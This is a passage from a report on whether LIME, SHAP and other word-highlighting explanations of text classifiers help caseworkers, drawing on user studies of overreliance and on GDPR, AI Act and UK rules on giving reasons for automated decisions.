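| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The first measure is the AUC, with longer passages counting for more. The second is close to average precision. On this measure, random scores should get a result near the share of passages that the annotators marked, so the figure of 0.53 suggests that they marked about half. Marked passages are easy to pick out when they make up half of a judgment, and a caseworker would want far less highlighted.

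LIME's scores here are well above chance, although Indian judgments are about as long as the Danish files. The scoring method may have helped, because Rawal and colleagues compared whole passages of at least 75 characters. If LIME overrates one word in a passage and underrates another, the errors can partly cancel out, whereas the Danish specialists saw every wrongly marked word.

The annotations come from *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 15,000 judgments from India's Supreme Court and High Courts. The ten annotators were mainly third- and fourth-year law students. Each read about 30 judgments a week and marked the passages pivotal to the judge's reasoning, without adding their own legal analysis. One student read each judgment, and senior experts settled doubtful points.

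These documents therefore contain the court's reasons, which the Danish researchers had deliberately removed from theirs. One of the Indian texts includes the court's opinion that a company could not deduct the sums it had claimed, and the classifier had to predict whether the company's appeal would fail. An explanation scores well if it finds the passages where the judge explains the outcome. A claimant's letter has no such passages because nobody has decided the case yet, so SHAP's score of 0.74 is a poor guide to how well it would do on incoming letters.

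Rawal and colleagues also dropped every case the classifier got wrong. This was reasonable, because the students had marked the grounds for the real outcome and the classifier had predicted the opposite one. But a reviewer hearing an appeal most needs an explanation when the classifier has made a mistake, and the comparison does not cover those cases. The researchers say that "quality" in their results means only agreement with law students, not necessarily a better explanation.

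Rule of Thumb's lead of 0.03 over SHAP is small for 101 cases, and here too the researchers were testing their own method. The speed difference is much clearer. On a laptop without a graphics processor, SHAP took an average of 22 minutes per case. Rule of Thumb took 19 minutes to produce its first explanation and almost no time for each one after that.

### When a specialist agrees with the marks

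Suppose a network has learned nothing about asylum except how often applicants from each country succeed. If applicants from a country rarely succeed, the network predicts rejection for the next one, and a faithful heatmap marks that applicant's citizenship. A specialist would probably approve of the mark, because citizenship matters in every asylum case. Barale and colleagues point out that nationality, religion and political opinion are among the legal grounds for protection. Yet the network would give two applicants from the same country the same score even if one had medical evidence of torture and the other had no evidence. SIDU-TXT's marks on citizenship, religion and ethnicity are as consistent with this network as with one that weighs the whole claim.

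A specialist's approval still means that the marks lead to parts of the file that a lawyer would want to read, which saves time in a file of 5,000 words. But an office that only wants help finding the medical evidence could use a search tool and wouldn't need to predict the outcome.

Disapproval is harder to interpret. When an explanation marks stop words, a specialist can't tell from the file whether the explanation is wrong or the network relied on those words.

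Specialists could contribute more if, before seeing any heatmap, they marked the passages that ought to decide each case. An analyst would then delete those passages from one copy of the file and randomly chosen passages of the same total length from another. The analyst would measure the change in the score, in log-odds, because a classifier that rejects almost everyone will seldom change its label. If deleting the specialists' passages moves the score by 1.2 on average and deleting random ones moves it by 0.3, the classifier responds to what the specialists consider important. If the two figures are 0.35 and 0.3, it mostly ignores those passages, which a sensible-looking heatmap would hide.

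This tests the classifier without relying on LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method. The Indian annotations could already be used to run the test on court judgments. To run it on its own files, an office would need legal specialists to mark them. At the students' pace of about 30 documents a week each, two people could mark 200 files in under four weeks.

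## Whether reviewers understand the explanations and decide better with them

The Danish asylum specialists rated explanations but did not decide any cases with them. A caseworker may rate an explanation highly and still misread its marks, or read them correctly but be unable to predict how the classifier will treat the next letter. Even a caseworker who can predict the classifier's output may decide cases no better than before. Researchers have tested reading, predicting and deciding in separate experiments, most of them published between 2018 and 2023 and most with crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments.

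### Reading the marks

Most displays colour the important words, with a darker shade for a larger attribution. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the shades as intended. They showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short English review sentences and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. They assigned the shades at random because a faithful explanation may mark words whose importance makes no sense to a person, and the reader should still be able to see which words it marks most strongly.

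The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But the ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word fills a larger coloured area. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings too, which suggests that people were partly reporting which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a full stop marked in red only a 3, because they could not see why a full stop would matter.

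A caseworker would probably make the same mistakes. If "not" and "homeless" have the same shade, "homeless" is likely to look more important, because it is longer and is the word a caseworker would look for. In "I do not feel safe", the display would understate the importance of "not", the word that matters most.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 English speakers and attributions from a real classifier. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, while most other effects appeared in only one or two. In the last study they also tried equally wide bars above the words instead of colour, and the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the shades to offset the expected errors stopped ratings from drifting over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

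Neighbouring words also affect how important a word looks. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 100 crowd workers and sentences from Wikipedia. Of these workers, 64 saw random shades and 36 saw shades based on SHAP values for BART-large-MNLI, the model in DWP's whitemail scanner. Word length again affected the ratings. The shade of a neighbouring word did too, and its effect depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. With random shades, a dark "New" tended to make "York" look more important than its own shade implied, while a dark neighbour outside the phrase tended to make a word look less important. Neighbours also influenced the ratings with SHAP values, but in a different pattern. This is a further reason to mark whole phrases, as SHAP's text plot sometimes does.

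### Marks on Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu text

In some languages, reviewers may be unable to read the marked words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examines the charts that SHAP and LIME software draws for languages written from right to left. The attributions are correct, but the charts can print the letters of each word in reverse order. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, whose letters join and change shape within a word, the charts can also separate the joined letters.

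The cause is Matplotlib, the drawing library that both packages use for these charts. To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words in each language, had text-recognition software read them back, and calculated the character error rate. This is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into the other, divided by the length of the original word. An English label that read "noitcive" instead of "eviction" would need six changes for eight letters, a rate of 0.75. The default charts did worse than that in every language:

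| | Matplotlib 3.10.8, default | 3.10.8 with the usual workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0, default | 3.11.0 with the usual workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu in the better columns come mostly from the recognition software, which also makes errors on correctly drawn words in those languages.

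Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, corrects the order and joining of Arabic letters. But many programmers had already added a workaround that reverses the text before Matplotlib draws it. The new version reverses it again, so a display that used to work could become unreadable after a routine update, with no error message. An office that handles asylum files or correspondence in Arabic should therefore check its charts after every update. Someone who reads Arabic has to do this, because other officials will not notice that the letters are in the wrong order.

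Zia and Malik's own package drew the words correctly with both versions of Matplotlib. It draws each label as an image, so blind staff can't read the labels with a screen reader, and the chart itself still runs from left to right. Zia and Malik did not test whether native readers understand the corrected charts. They tested only charts, and a web page that colours the words inside a letter may already show them correctly, because the browser arranges the text.

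### Predicting what the classifier will do

A caseworker who understands a classifier should be able to predict how it will label a new letter. Researchers call this simulatability. It helps because staff who can predict the classifier's mistakes know which letters to read more carefully.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In one task, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In another task, they saw a case with the model's prediction and had to say whether the prediction would change for an altered version of the case. Hase and Bansal included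 equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so nobody could do well just by knowing the true answer.

Some students worked with excerpts from film reviews, others with a table of personal details from which a model predicted income. The results for LIME differed greatly:

| | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
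| Film reviews (text) | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Income records (table) | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |

Only the result for tabular data is statistically significant. The text result does not rule out a useful gain, because each combination of method and data averaged only about four tests. But the difference has a plausible cause. Every record in a table has the same few variables, so what a student learns about age in one record applies to the next, whereas the words marked in one review may not occur in another.

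For example, the model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it as negative. LIME had given the three original words weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so the explanation gave no sign that changing them would reverse the label. Only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right after students had seen various kinds of explanations.

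The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, although it had barely improved their predictions. Hase and Bansal also did not find that students were more often right when they rated an explanation highly. If an office surveys its staff about a new display, high ratings may therefore not mean that the display helps them predict what the model will do.

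In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues gave people more practice. They recruited 173 crowd workers and used classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label and then had up to three minutes to rewrite the text so that the classifier became less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. They saw the new score after every edit. Each person did 20 training reviews, with marked words for some groups, and 10 test reviews without marks. Most of the groups worked with BERT:

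| Shown during training | Labels guessed correctly | Average fall in confidence at test (points) | Labels changed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Marks from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same marks and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly helped people guess the label. People given LIME explanations also did no better at the editing than people given none, even during training, when the marks were on the screen. They did follow the marks, since 57% of their first deletions were among the top fifth of marked words.

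The list of cue words made a clear difference. Arora and colleagues produced it by running BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, fitting a linear model to its outputs, and listing the 20 strongest words for each label. This is a global explanation, so participants could use it on reviews they had not seen. DWP could make such a list for its journal tool directly from the phrase weights. A case manager who read it would know which ways of describing a crisis the tool is likely to miss.

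### Deciding with the marks in view

In the experiments closest to casework, people make the decision themselves. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan also used equal numbers of genuine and fake hotel reviews. Eighty crowd workers saw each display, and each worker judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The classifier was linear, and the display marked the ten words with the largest weights. The marks were therefore faithful to the classifier, although they did not show which label each word supported.

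| Shown with the review | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and marked words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| The classifier alone | 87% |

Marked words without the label improved accuracy only slightly. With the label, they added more than ten points, which looks like good evidence for explanations. But people may have done better because the marks made them follow the classifier more often, whether or not they understood anything about the review. Participants who saw the label and the marks agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time. If they had agreed equally often with its right and wrong labels, their accuracy would have been:

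0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

That is almost the 72.5% they achieved, so very little of the gain can have come from telling correct labels from wrong ones. Lai and Tan also marked words at random for one group, who agreed with the classifier 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label. The real marks did better than the random ones, but much of their effect came from having any marks at all.

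If a classifier is right 87% of the time and a person is guessing, the person does well to follow it more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, LIME explained RoBERTa's labels through words marked in the text. Experts wrote the explanations for the logic questions. The model was right on 84% of the reviews, and the largest bonuses required at least 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn them by copying the model.

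On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's label and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either people or the model alone. Adding LIME's marks gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Researchers call the second effect overreliance, meaning that people accept an output they should reject. On book reviews, the marks helped by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes there were mostly easy to see, so participants learned to rely on it less.

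Neither the rule nor the exception is firmly established, because the model was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 logic questions. Hundreds of people took part, but a different eight reviews could have given a different result.

Even so, an office should take overreliance seriously, because its cost depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose that marks raise the share of right flags that caseworkers accept from 80% to 88%, and the share of wrong flags they accept from 30% to 45%. These figures are invented, but the direction is the one Bansal and colleagues found on beer reviews. For every 100 flags, the effect on the number of right decisions would be:

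| Right flags in every 100 | Gained on right flags | Lost on wrong flags | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6.7 | 2.4 | +4.3 |
| 65 | 5.2 | 5.3 | about 0 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 12.8 | −11.6 |

The same display and behaviour help in the first row and do harm in the last, where precision is about the same as that of DWP's journal tool. A wrong flag from that tool has minor consequences, but if its flags led to fraud investigations, about a dozen more people in every 100 flagged would be investigated without cause.

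### The verification argument

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the beer and book experiments, later proposed a reason for results like these. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is right. An account of how the model reached the answer does not normally let them do that.

In their example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the program or solve the maze themselves. If the program draws the path, the person can see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes for which the program's path is wrong, and the two together can do better than either alone, even if the program makes more mistakes than the person. Many mathematical problems are also slow to solve but have solutions that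 are quick to check.

Marked words in a hotel review, by contrast, show that the classifier relied on "my" and "family", but a reader who knows this still can't tell whether the review is fake. Marks that look sensible encourage trust, and people often find a way to explain odd ones. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness, the main concern of the technical research, hardly matters for decisions about individual cases.

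They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In 24 it did not. In 21 of those, the person and the model together failed to beat the better of the two, and in the other three they did just as well without explanations. In the five results where people could check the answer, the person and the model together did better than either alone. All five results that used highlighted text were among the 24 where the explanation did not allow the check.

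The sorting is less conclusive than it looks from the numbers. After the results were known, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and there were only five successes. They also describe checking as a matter of degree, which makes it easier to fit a result to the theory afterwards.

Fok and Weld's standard is also demanding, since it requires the caseworker and the classifier together to beat the classifier alone. An office may want only a tool that saves time without making decisions worse, and a public body often can't let the classifier act alone anyway. Fok and Weld do count decisions that use fewer resources as a kind of success, but nearly all the experiments they cite measured accuracy. They also limit their claim to decisions about single cases, so it doesn't cover the work of LIME's original users, who picked the better of two classifiers and deleted bad cues from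 one.

The most important objection for casework is that caseworkers may have to read much longer texts than the participants in the beer and book experiments did. Those participants took about 17 seconds per review, so a mark on the decisive sentence saved them almost no time. But if a ten-page letter is labelled "risk of homelessness" and the display marks "bailiffs are coming on Friday" on page seven, the caseworker can turn to that page, read the paragraph and decide whether the label is right. The mark then helps the caseworker check the label, just as the path through the maze helps someone check the solution. Fok and Weld accept a similar case, in which a system answers a factual question and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that contains the answer.

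Marked words help a reviewer check a label only if a passage in the text can confirm it. A sentence about bailiffs can confirm that a letter mentions eviction, but nothing in a case file can confirm a prediction that a child will return to their parents within a year. A letter with no useful marks may also still contain an urgent sentence, so a caseworker who wants to check a "not urgent" label has to read the whole letter.

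If the purpose is to help reviewers find the decisive passage, it does not matter whether the classifier used that passage, and a language model asked to quote the relevant sentence might work better than LIME.

### From crowd workers to officials

A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no experiment that measured whether caseworkers, civil servants or judges decide better with marked text. The studies it did find are small or measure something else. *XAM* (2025) presents a tool for identifying a text's author, with highlighted passages as explanations. In its user study, three graduate students each did ten tasks. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), legal experts assessed passages that two methods had extracted from human rights cases to explain a classifier's predictions, but they did not decide the cases. The researchers gave up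 on having them judge passages one at a time because a single passage conveyed very little about the outcome, although a set of passages could still be informative.

Conclusions about officials therefore rest mainly on comparing their work with the experiments. Officials know far more than the crowd workers, who could not tell fake hotel reviews from real ones and so had little reason to overrule the classifier. A benefits caseworker often has good grounds to think a flag is wrong. The results with book reviews suggest that people rely less on a model when they can see its mistakes, which is probably the best reason to expect less overreliance from experienced staff.

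Other differences suggest that caseworkers might do worse than the participants in these experiments. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and some changed their approach after the model had misled them. A caseworker may not learn that a decision was wrong until months later, if at all. Half of Lai and Tan's reviews were fake, so participants expected to find fakes. In an office the important cases are rare, and a caseworker who has accepted 200 correct "routine" labels in a row is poorly prepared to notice a wrong one.

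Time pressure probably makes this worse. About three in ten of the participants who mentioned using the marks on beer and book reviews said they used them to read faster. Skimming does little harm in a short review, but a caseworker who reads only the marked words can get a case wrong when a letter mentions an eviction on page one and its cancellation on page four. The legal experts who assessed human rights cases spent roughly an hour on each decision, which few caseworkers could do.

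Officials have more reason than crowd workers to read carefully, because they sign the decision and may have to defend it on appeal, while crowd workers risk only a few cents. But accountability could also push officials to follow the classifier's flag, since wrongly overruling it may be harder to defend than wrongly following it. None of these experiments tested which motive is stronger.

The closest observations of officials at work come from a child welfare department in Colorado, where researchers from MIT and elsewhere watched call screeners and built displays for them (Zewe, 2021, *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*). The model used a table of more than 100 factors, such as the parents' ages and past court involvement, so the results do not apply directly to text. Screeners worked in teams and took about ten minutes per case, mostly to discuss risk factors.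 More than 90% found a bar chart of the factors useful, and it generally increased their trust in the predictions.

Given Hase and Bansal's results, this is weak evidence that the chart improved decisions, and the researchers had not yet measured whether it did. Greater trust is not a benefit in itself, since Lai and Tan produced it with random marks. The screeners struggled most with the factors themselves. For example, three earlier referrals could lower a child's score because the average in the database was higher than three. A screener who saw that would reasonably conclude that the model was broken. A word in a letter can mislead in the same way, for example when an explanation marks "safe" as a sign of danger.

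### Training and better displays

Supporters of explanations can reply that the experiments tested untrained people with crude displays, and there is some evidence for this. In Lai and Tan's study, participants who saw marked words without labels seemed to learn mostly from the three worked examples at the start. One example was a fake review full of marked first-person words, and a participant reported looking for "My" and "I" in the other reviews. Lai and Tan therefore recommend proper tutorials, but they did not test any. Arora and colleagues came closer to testing training with their cue words, which taught people enough to change the classifier's output but not to predict it.

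The wording of an accuracy statement can also affect how often people follow a classifier. Lai and Tan told some participants that the classifier was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance when two labels are equally common. These participants still followed it more often than people who had been told nothing about its accuracy. When the statement added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about ten percentage points, to roughly the level of people who saw the label alone. This suggests that people understand counts better than percentages. An office could easily print "about 15 of every 100 flags like this are right" beside a flag, but the experiment does not show that this would improve decisions about real flags, because its participants were reading a false statement about a good classifier.

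Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance with a display that changed with the model's confidence. When confidence was above about 89%, the display marked only the words that supported the model's label. Below that, it also marked the words that supported the opposite label, in another colour. People agreed with the model less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a label still has to find the right answer. The display also gave no warning when the model was confident and wrong.

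Whether people see the model's answer before or after forming their own may matter more than the marks. In these experiments they saw it before, and a first answer tends to pull later judgements towards it. Bansal and colleagues point to earlier experiments on bail and lending decisions in which people answered first and then saw the model's advice. This helped, though the people still did no better than the model alone. A caseworker working this way would have to read the letter before seeing the flag, and so would lose most of the time the flag was meant to save.

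Before relying on any of these remedies, an office can test how its own staff use a display. Senior staff would first agree on the right labels for 60 old letters, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. Thirty caseworkers would then judge the letters, some with the label alone and some with the label and the marks. The office would need to count accepted right labels and accepted wrong labels separately. If the marks raise acceptance of right labels by 8 points and of wrong labels by 15, the office can combine these results with the precision it measures in live use to work out its own version of the table for 84, 65 and 15 right flags. With 30 wrong labels, each caseworker would face nearly four times as many classifier mistakes as a participant in the beer experiment did, so the result would depend much less on a few unusual letters.

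## Whether marked words can serve as reasons for a decision

Marking the decisive sentence in a ten-page letter can save a caseworker time. But if the office refuses the claim, the person who wrote the letter needs to know why, and the office often has a legal duty to explain. An office that already runs LIME or SHAP may be tempted to print the marked words in the decision letter as its only explanation.

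### Causes and reasons

An attribution, such as +0.31 for "savings", describes a cause of the classifier's score, whereas a reason for a decision connects a fact about the person to a legal rule. People with more than £16,000 in savings generally can't get Universal Credit, so "you have savings of £17,200, which is above the limit of £16,000" is a reason for refusing it.

The claimant can dispute that sentence on several grounds. For example, the balance may have been £15,200 on the relevant date, or part of the money may be a compensation payment that the rules disregard. The claimant cannot dispute "Savings: +0.31" in the same way, because they did write the word and could only challenge the number by rerunning the software.

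Suppose that a classifier recommends asylum refusals, and two applicants receive refusals with the same marked words and the same attributions:

| | Refusal A | Refusal B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words | "later", "remembered", "brother" | "later", "remembered", "brother" |
| What the file contains | Two interviews that conflict about whether the brother was arrested | One consistent account, in which the interpreter often says "I later remembered" |
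| What the official did | Asked the applicant about the conflict and rejected the explanation | Accepted the recommendation |
| Ground for refusal | The account is not credible on a central point | None |

Refusal A may be lawful, because an official can properly weigh a contradiction about a central event. Refusal B rests on an interpreter's turn of phrase. More faithful marks would not help a reviewer tell them apart, because the classifier may have reacted to the phrase in the same way in both files, and then a faithful explanation must be the same for both. The refusals differ in what the official found and how it bears on asylum law, which neither LIME nor SHAP measures.

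Officials' written reasons don't reliably record what caused a decision either, so a defender of LIME could fairly ask why software should meet a higher standard. An official may refuse a claim because they dislike the applicant's manner, then cite inconsistent dates. But citing the dates commits the department to a claim that a tribunal can check against the interview record, whatever the official was thinking. Hidden causes still matter, because a court can overturn a decision that something irrelevant influenced. Attributions may therefore be useful as evidence of what influenced a decision, even if they can't justify it.

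### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

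An office with human caseworkers may still fall under both articles despite the word "solely", and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this more likely in December 2023 with its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a bank refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

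The judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it doesn't settle how to treat a score that an authority calculates for its own staff. Its reasoning seems to apply to a benefits office where officials confirm 990 of every 1,000 recommended refusals without looking further into the file. It applies much less easily to a flag that only affects how soon someone reads a message.

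In February 2025 the CJEU explained what a person can ask for under Article 15(1)(h). The case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her only an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and "easily accessible", in a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection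 blog.

Telling people what different data would have changed a decision needs some care when the data is a letter. In credit scoring, a company can tell a customer that another €200 of monthly income would have changed the result, and income is a fact about the customer. Deleting a word from a letter often leaves the facts unchanged. A claimant who learns that her claim would have passed without the phrase "my partner" knows how to word her next letter, but she still doesn't know whether the office believes she lives with someone. A more useful comparison would change the stated fact, for instance by scoring a version of the letter in which she says she lives alone.

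Article 22 of the GDPR could still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft from the member states appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August.

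### The AI Act and its postponed duties

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an official makes with a system's help. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an authority decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

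An attribution explains neither the system's role in a decision nor the decision's main elements. The system's role might be that it sent the file to a senior caseworker, and the main elements of a refusal are the findings that led to it. BEUC (2026), the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't say this explicitly, but an explanation that left a person unable to object to anything would hardly be meaningful.

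The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the officials who oversee them interpret the output correctly, taking account of "the interpretation tools and methods available". These officials must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, and to override it. LIME and SHAP could count as interpretation tools, but an office that gave its staff a good display would still have done nothing for the applicant's rights under Article 86.

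Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems for judging eligibility for public benefits and for helping to examine asylum claims. According to Kowalski, under the Commission's draft guidelines a system stays on the list even if a human is involved. A provider can assess its own system as exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A tool that sorts post by subject would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that rates the credibility of asylum claims would not.

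Most of these rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union. These are the resulting dates:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |
| Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements, for Annex III uses such as benefits and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
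| The same requirements for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that are already in use | 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that Annex III already identifies these systems clearly enough. An authority could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that it has until 2030 to comply for a system it was already using. Someone refused a benefit in 2027 would have a stronger case under the GDPR and national law.

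### UK law and the duty to give reasons

The AI Act doesn't bind the UK, whose rules on automated decisions are now also looser than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. In more situations than before, organisations can make significant decisions without human involvement. The limits are tighter when a decision uses sensitive data such as health information, which claimants' letters are full of. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

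These safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so they may still apply when a caseworker only clicks "confirm".

Administrative law adds duties that apply whether or not a decision is automated. English courts recognise no general duty to give reasons, but fairness often requires them, as the House of Lords held in *Doody* in 1993, and so do many statutes. In *South Bucks v Porter*, a 2004 planning case that later courts have often cited, the House of Lords held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can understand why the authority decided as it did and how it resolved the main points in dispute. The Immigration Rules require asylum refusals to state the reasons "in fact and law".

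The Immigration Rules require reasons to state both the law and the facts. A list of marked words contains no law, and it contains facts only if the words happen to state them.

### The argument for marked words, premise by premise

A department that wanted to rely on marked words would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The marked words accurately show what the classifier responded to.
2. The claimant can understand them.
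3. They are complete enough for the claimant to contest the result.
4. An explanation of the score is an explanation of the decision.

If all four are true, printing the words would satisfy the duty.

How accurate the marked words are depends on the classifier. SHAP can be exact for a logistic regression like DWP's journal tool, but for a transformer even good test results don't establish that the marks on one claimant's letter are right. The CJEU's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" is awkward for LIME in particular, because LIME describes a surrogate model that the department did not use to score the letter. The department could answer that any concise explanation simplifies, and that the law requires meaningful information, not a complete account. That answer is fair as long as the simplification doesn't mislead, but it becomes hard to defend if the marked words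 change when someone reruns the software.

Few claimants could interpret "remembered: +0.21", so someone has to explain it in words. A caseworker might write "the system gave weight to your statement that you later remembered your brother's arrest", which is clear and still faithful to the attribution. "The system noticed that you contradicted yourself" is even clearer, but the contradiction is the caseworker's interpretation, and nothing in the attribution supports it. An account of what caused the output most easily turns into an unchecked reason when someone puts it into plain language.

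A bigger problem is that the marked words may account for only part of the difference between the score and the baseline. If the baseline is 0.10 and a 200-word letter scores 0.80, SHAP divides the difference of 0.70 among the 200 words. If the ten marked words account for 0.28, the other 190 share 0.42, or about 0.002 each on average. A claimant who explained away every marked word would have dealt with only 40% of the difference, and wouldn't know it. Printing all 200 numbers would be complete but useless to most people, and close to the bare algorithm that the CJEU considered insufficient.

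Many refusals also rest on something missing. For example, an office may refuse help with housing costs because the claimant sent no tenancy agreement. If the office writes "you did not send a tenancy agreement", the claimant knows what to do next. Marked words in the claimant's letter can't show that a document is missing, and they leave out anything the official took from other records, such as a payment history.

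The fourth premise fails even for a perfect explanation. If a department published every weight in its logistic regression, the applicant in refusal B could work out exactly how the score arose, including that "later remembered" added 1.3 to the log-odds. But no rule of asylum law makes that phrase count against the claim, and a threshold that the department chose for its software isn't such a rule either. Better explanation methods could strengthen the other premises, but not this one.

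In exceptional cases, the cause of the label and the reason for the decision are nearly the same. Suppose a classifier sorts letters by whether the writer wants to appeal, and the rules accept any clear written request. If the words "I want to appeal" are marked, an official could quote them as the reason for registering an appeal. They are a reason because they satisfy the rule, and they would be an equally good one if the official had found them unaided.

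### Marked words as supporting evidence

A more modest view, that attributions belong in the file as evidence alongside proper reasons, is much easier to defend. The GDPR requires an organisation to explain which data it used and how, and a tested attribution can help it do so. It can also give the applicant grounds for a challenge that would otherwise be hard to formulate.

In refusal B, the applicant's lawyer might see "later remembered" marked and ask the department to rescore the file without the phrase. If the score falls from 0.74 to 0.41, below a threshold of 0.50, the lawyer can tell the tribunal that the recommendation depended on a phrase the interpreter uses for everyone. The department then has to give a reason that doesn't depend on the phrase, and in refusal B it has none.

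The same test could produce the same two scores in refusal A, because the classifier may have responded to the phrase in the same way. But in refusal A the department can point to the two interviews and to the official's finding about them. The attribution leaves reviewers with the same question in both cases, and they can answer it only from the written reasons.

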